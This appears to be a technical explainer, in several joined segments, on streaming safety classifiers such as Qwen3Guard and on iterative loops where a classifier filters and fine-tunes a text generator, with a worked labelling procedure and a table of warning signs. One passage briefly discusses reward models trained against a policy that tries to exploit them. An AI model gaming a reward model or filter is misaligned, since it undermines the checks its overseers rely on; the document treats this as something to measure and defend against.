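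The report gives no results for the trained model with the live filter on top. Stream Qwen3Guard was trained partly on labels from Generative Qwen3Guard. To find where a response became unsafe, a program cut it off at each token and had several language models continue it. The program marked the first token after which Generative Qwen3Guard flagged at least 85% of the continuations, provided that another model agreed. The two classifiers therefore probably share mistakes, so a developer who wants to combine fine-tuning with the filter should measure the filter again on the trained model's text.

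No successor under the Qwen name has turned up, but other researchers have built on Qwen3Guard or compared their own systems with it. *TRACE* (2026) lists YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 classifier based on Qwen3 that explains its judgements and accepts custom risk categories. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which forecasts where a half-written response is heading, and compares it with Stream Qwen3Guard on timing and on how often each blocks harmless text. *PGuard* (2026) draws its safety signal from inside the protected model instead of running a separate one, but still used both versions of Qwen3Guard as baselines in November 2026.

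### Repeating the cycle

Peng and Sollami propose repeating the whole procedure in rounds. The language model writes descriptions, people label them, and the classifier learns from the labels. The classifier is then used to filter the model's text and to fine-tune the model, which writes the next batch. They expect both models to improve with each round and to adapt to new styles and kinds of image. XFBoost reports only one round, so it doesn't show whether later rounds help.

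Some evidence suggests that a filter works better when its reward model is trained against a policy that tries to exploit it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested this on film reviews. With 16 drafts, best-of-$n$ won 38.2% of comparisons with human-written text using the adversarially trained reward model, and 28.4% using the original. With 128 drafts the gap was smaller, with win rates of 36.8% and 34.2%.

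One round for the shop could look like this:

1. Sample drafts from the current model for new products. Keep the rejected ones.
2. Have people label a random selection of accepted drafts and a random selection of rejected ones, without showing them the classifier's verdict.
3. Use these labels to test the old classifier before retraining it.
4. Set some labels aside for the next test, add the rest to the old ones and retrain the classifier.
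5. Fine-tune the model, and run a control that trains on randomly chosen drafts.
6. Filter the output with a classifier that supplied no reward.

Step 2 needs the rejected drafts because published text alone doesn't show which good drafts the filter discards. Suppose the classifier accepts 9,000 of 10,000 drafts. In a sample, people reject 30 of 300 accepted drafts and approve 40 of 100 rejected ones. At those rates, the classifier accepts 900 bad drafts and rejects 400 good ones. It is 87% accurate, but it accepts 60% of the bad drafts (900 of 1,500).

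The control in step 5 comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If training on drafts chosen by the reward model does no better than training on randomly chosen ones, either the reward model or the drafts aren't providing a useful signal.

| What to track in each round | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accepted drafts that people reject | The share rises along with the acceptance rate |
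| Rejected drafts that people approve | The share is high for one kind of product |
| Drafts per published text | The number rises, or the loop often reaches its cap |
| Variety across products | Descriptions start to share phrases |
| Scores on unrelated tasks | They fall from one round to the next |
| Lead over the random control | It shrinks to nothing |

The model doesn't need fine-tuning in every round. Raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 90% saves 0.56 drafts per published text, but going from 90% to 95% saves only 0.06. A training run uses 410,000 drafts, so the second improvement takes about 7 million published texts to save as many drafts as the training used. Once the acceptance rate reaches 90%, it usually makes more sense to spend the money on labels and retrain only the filter.
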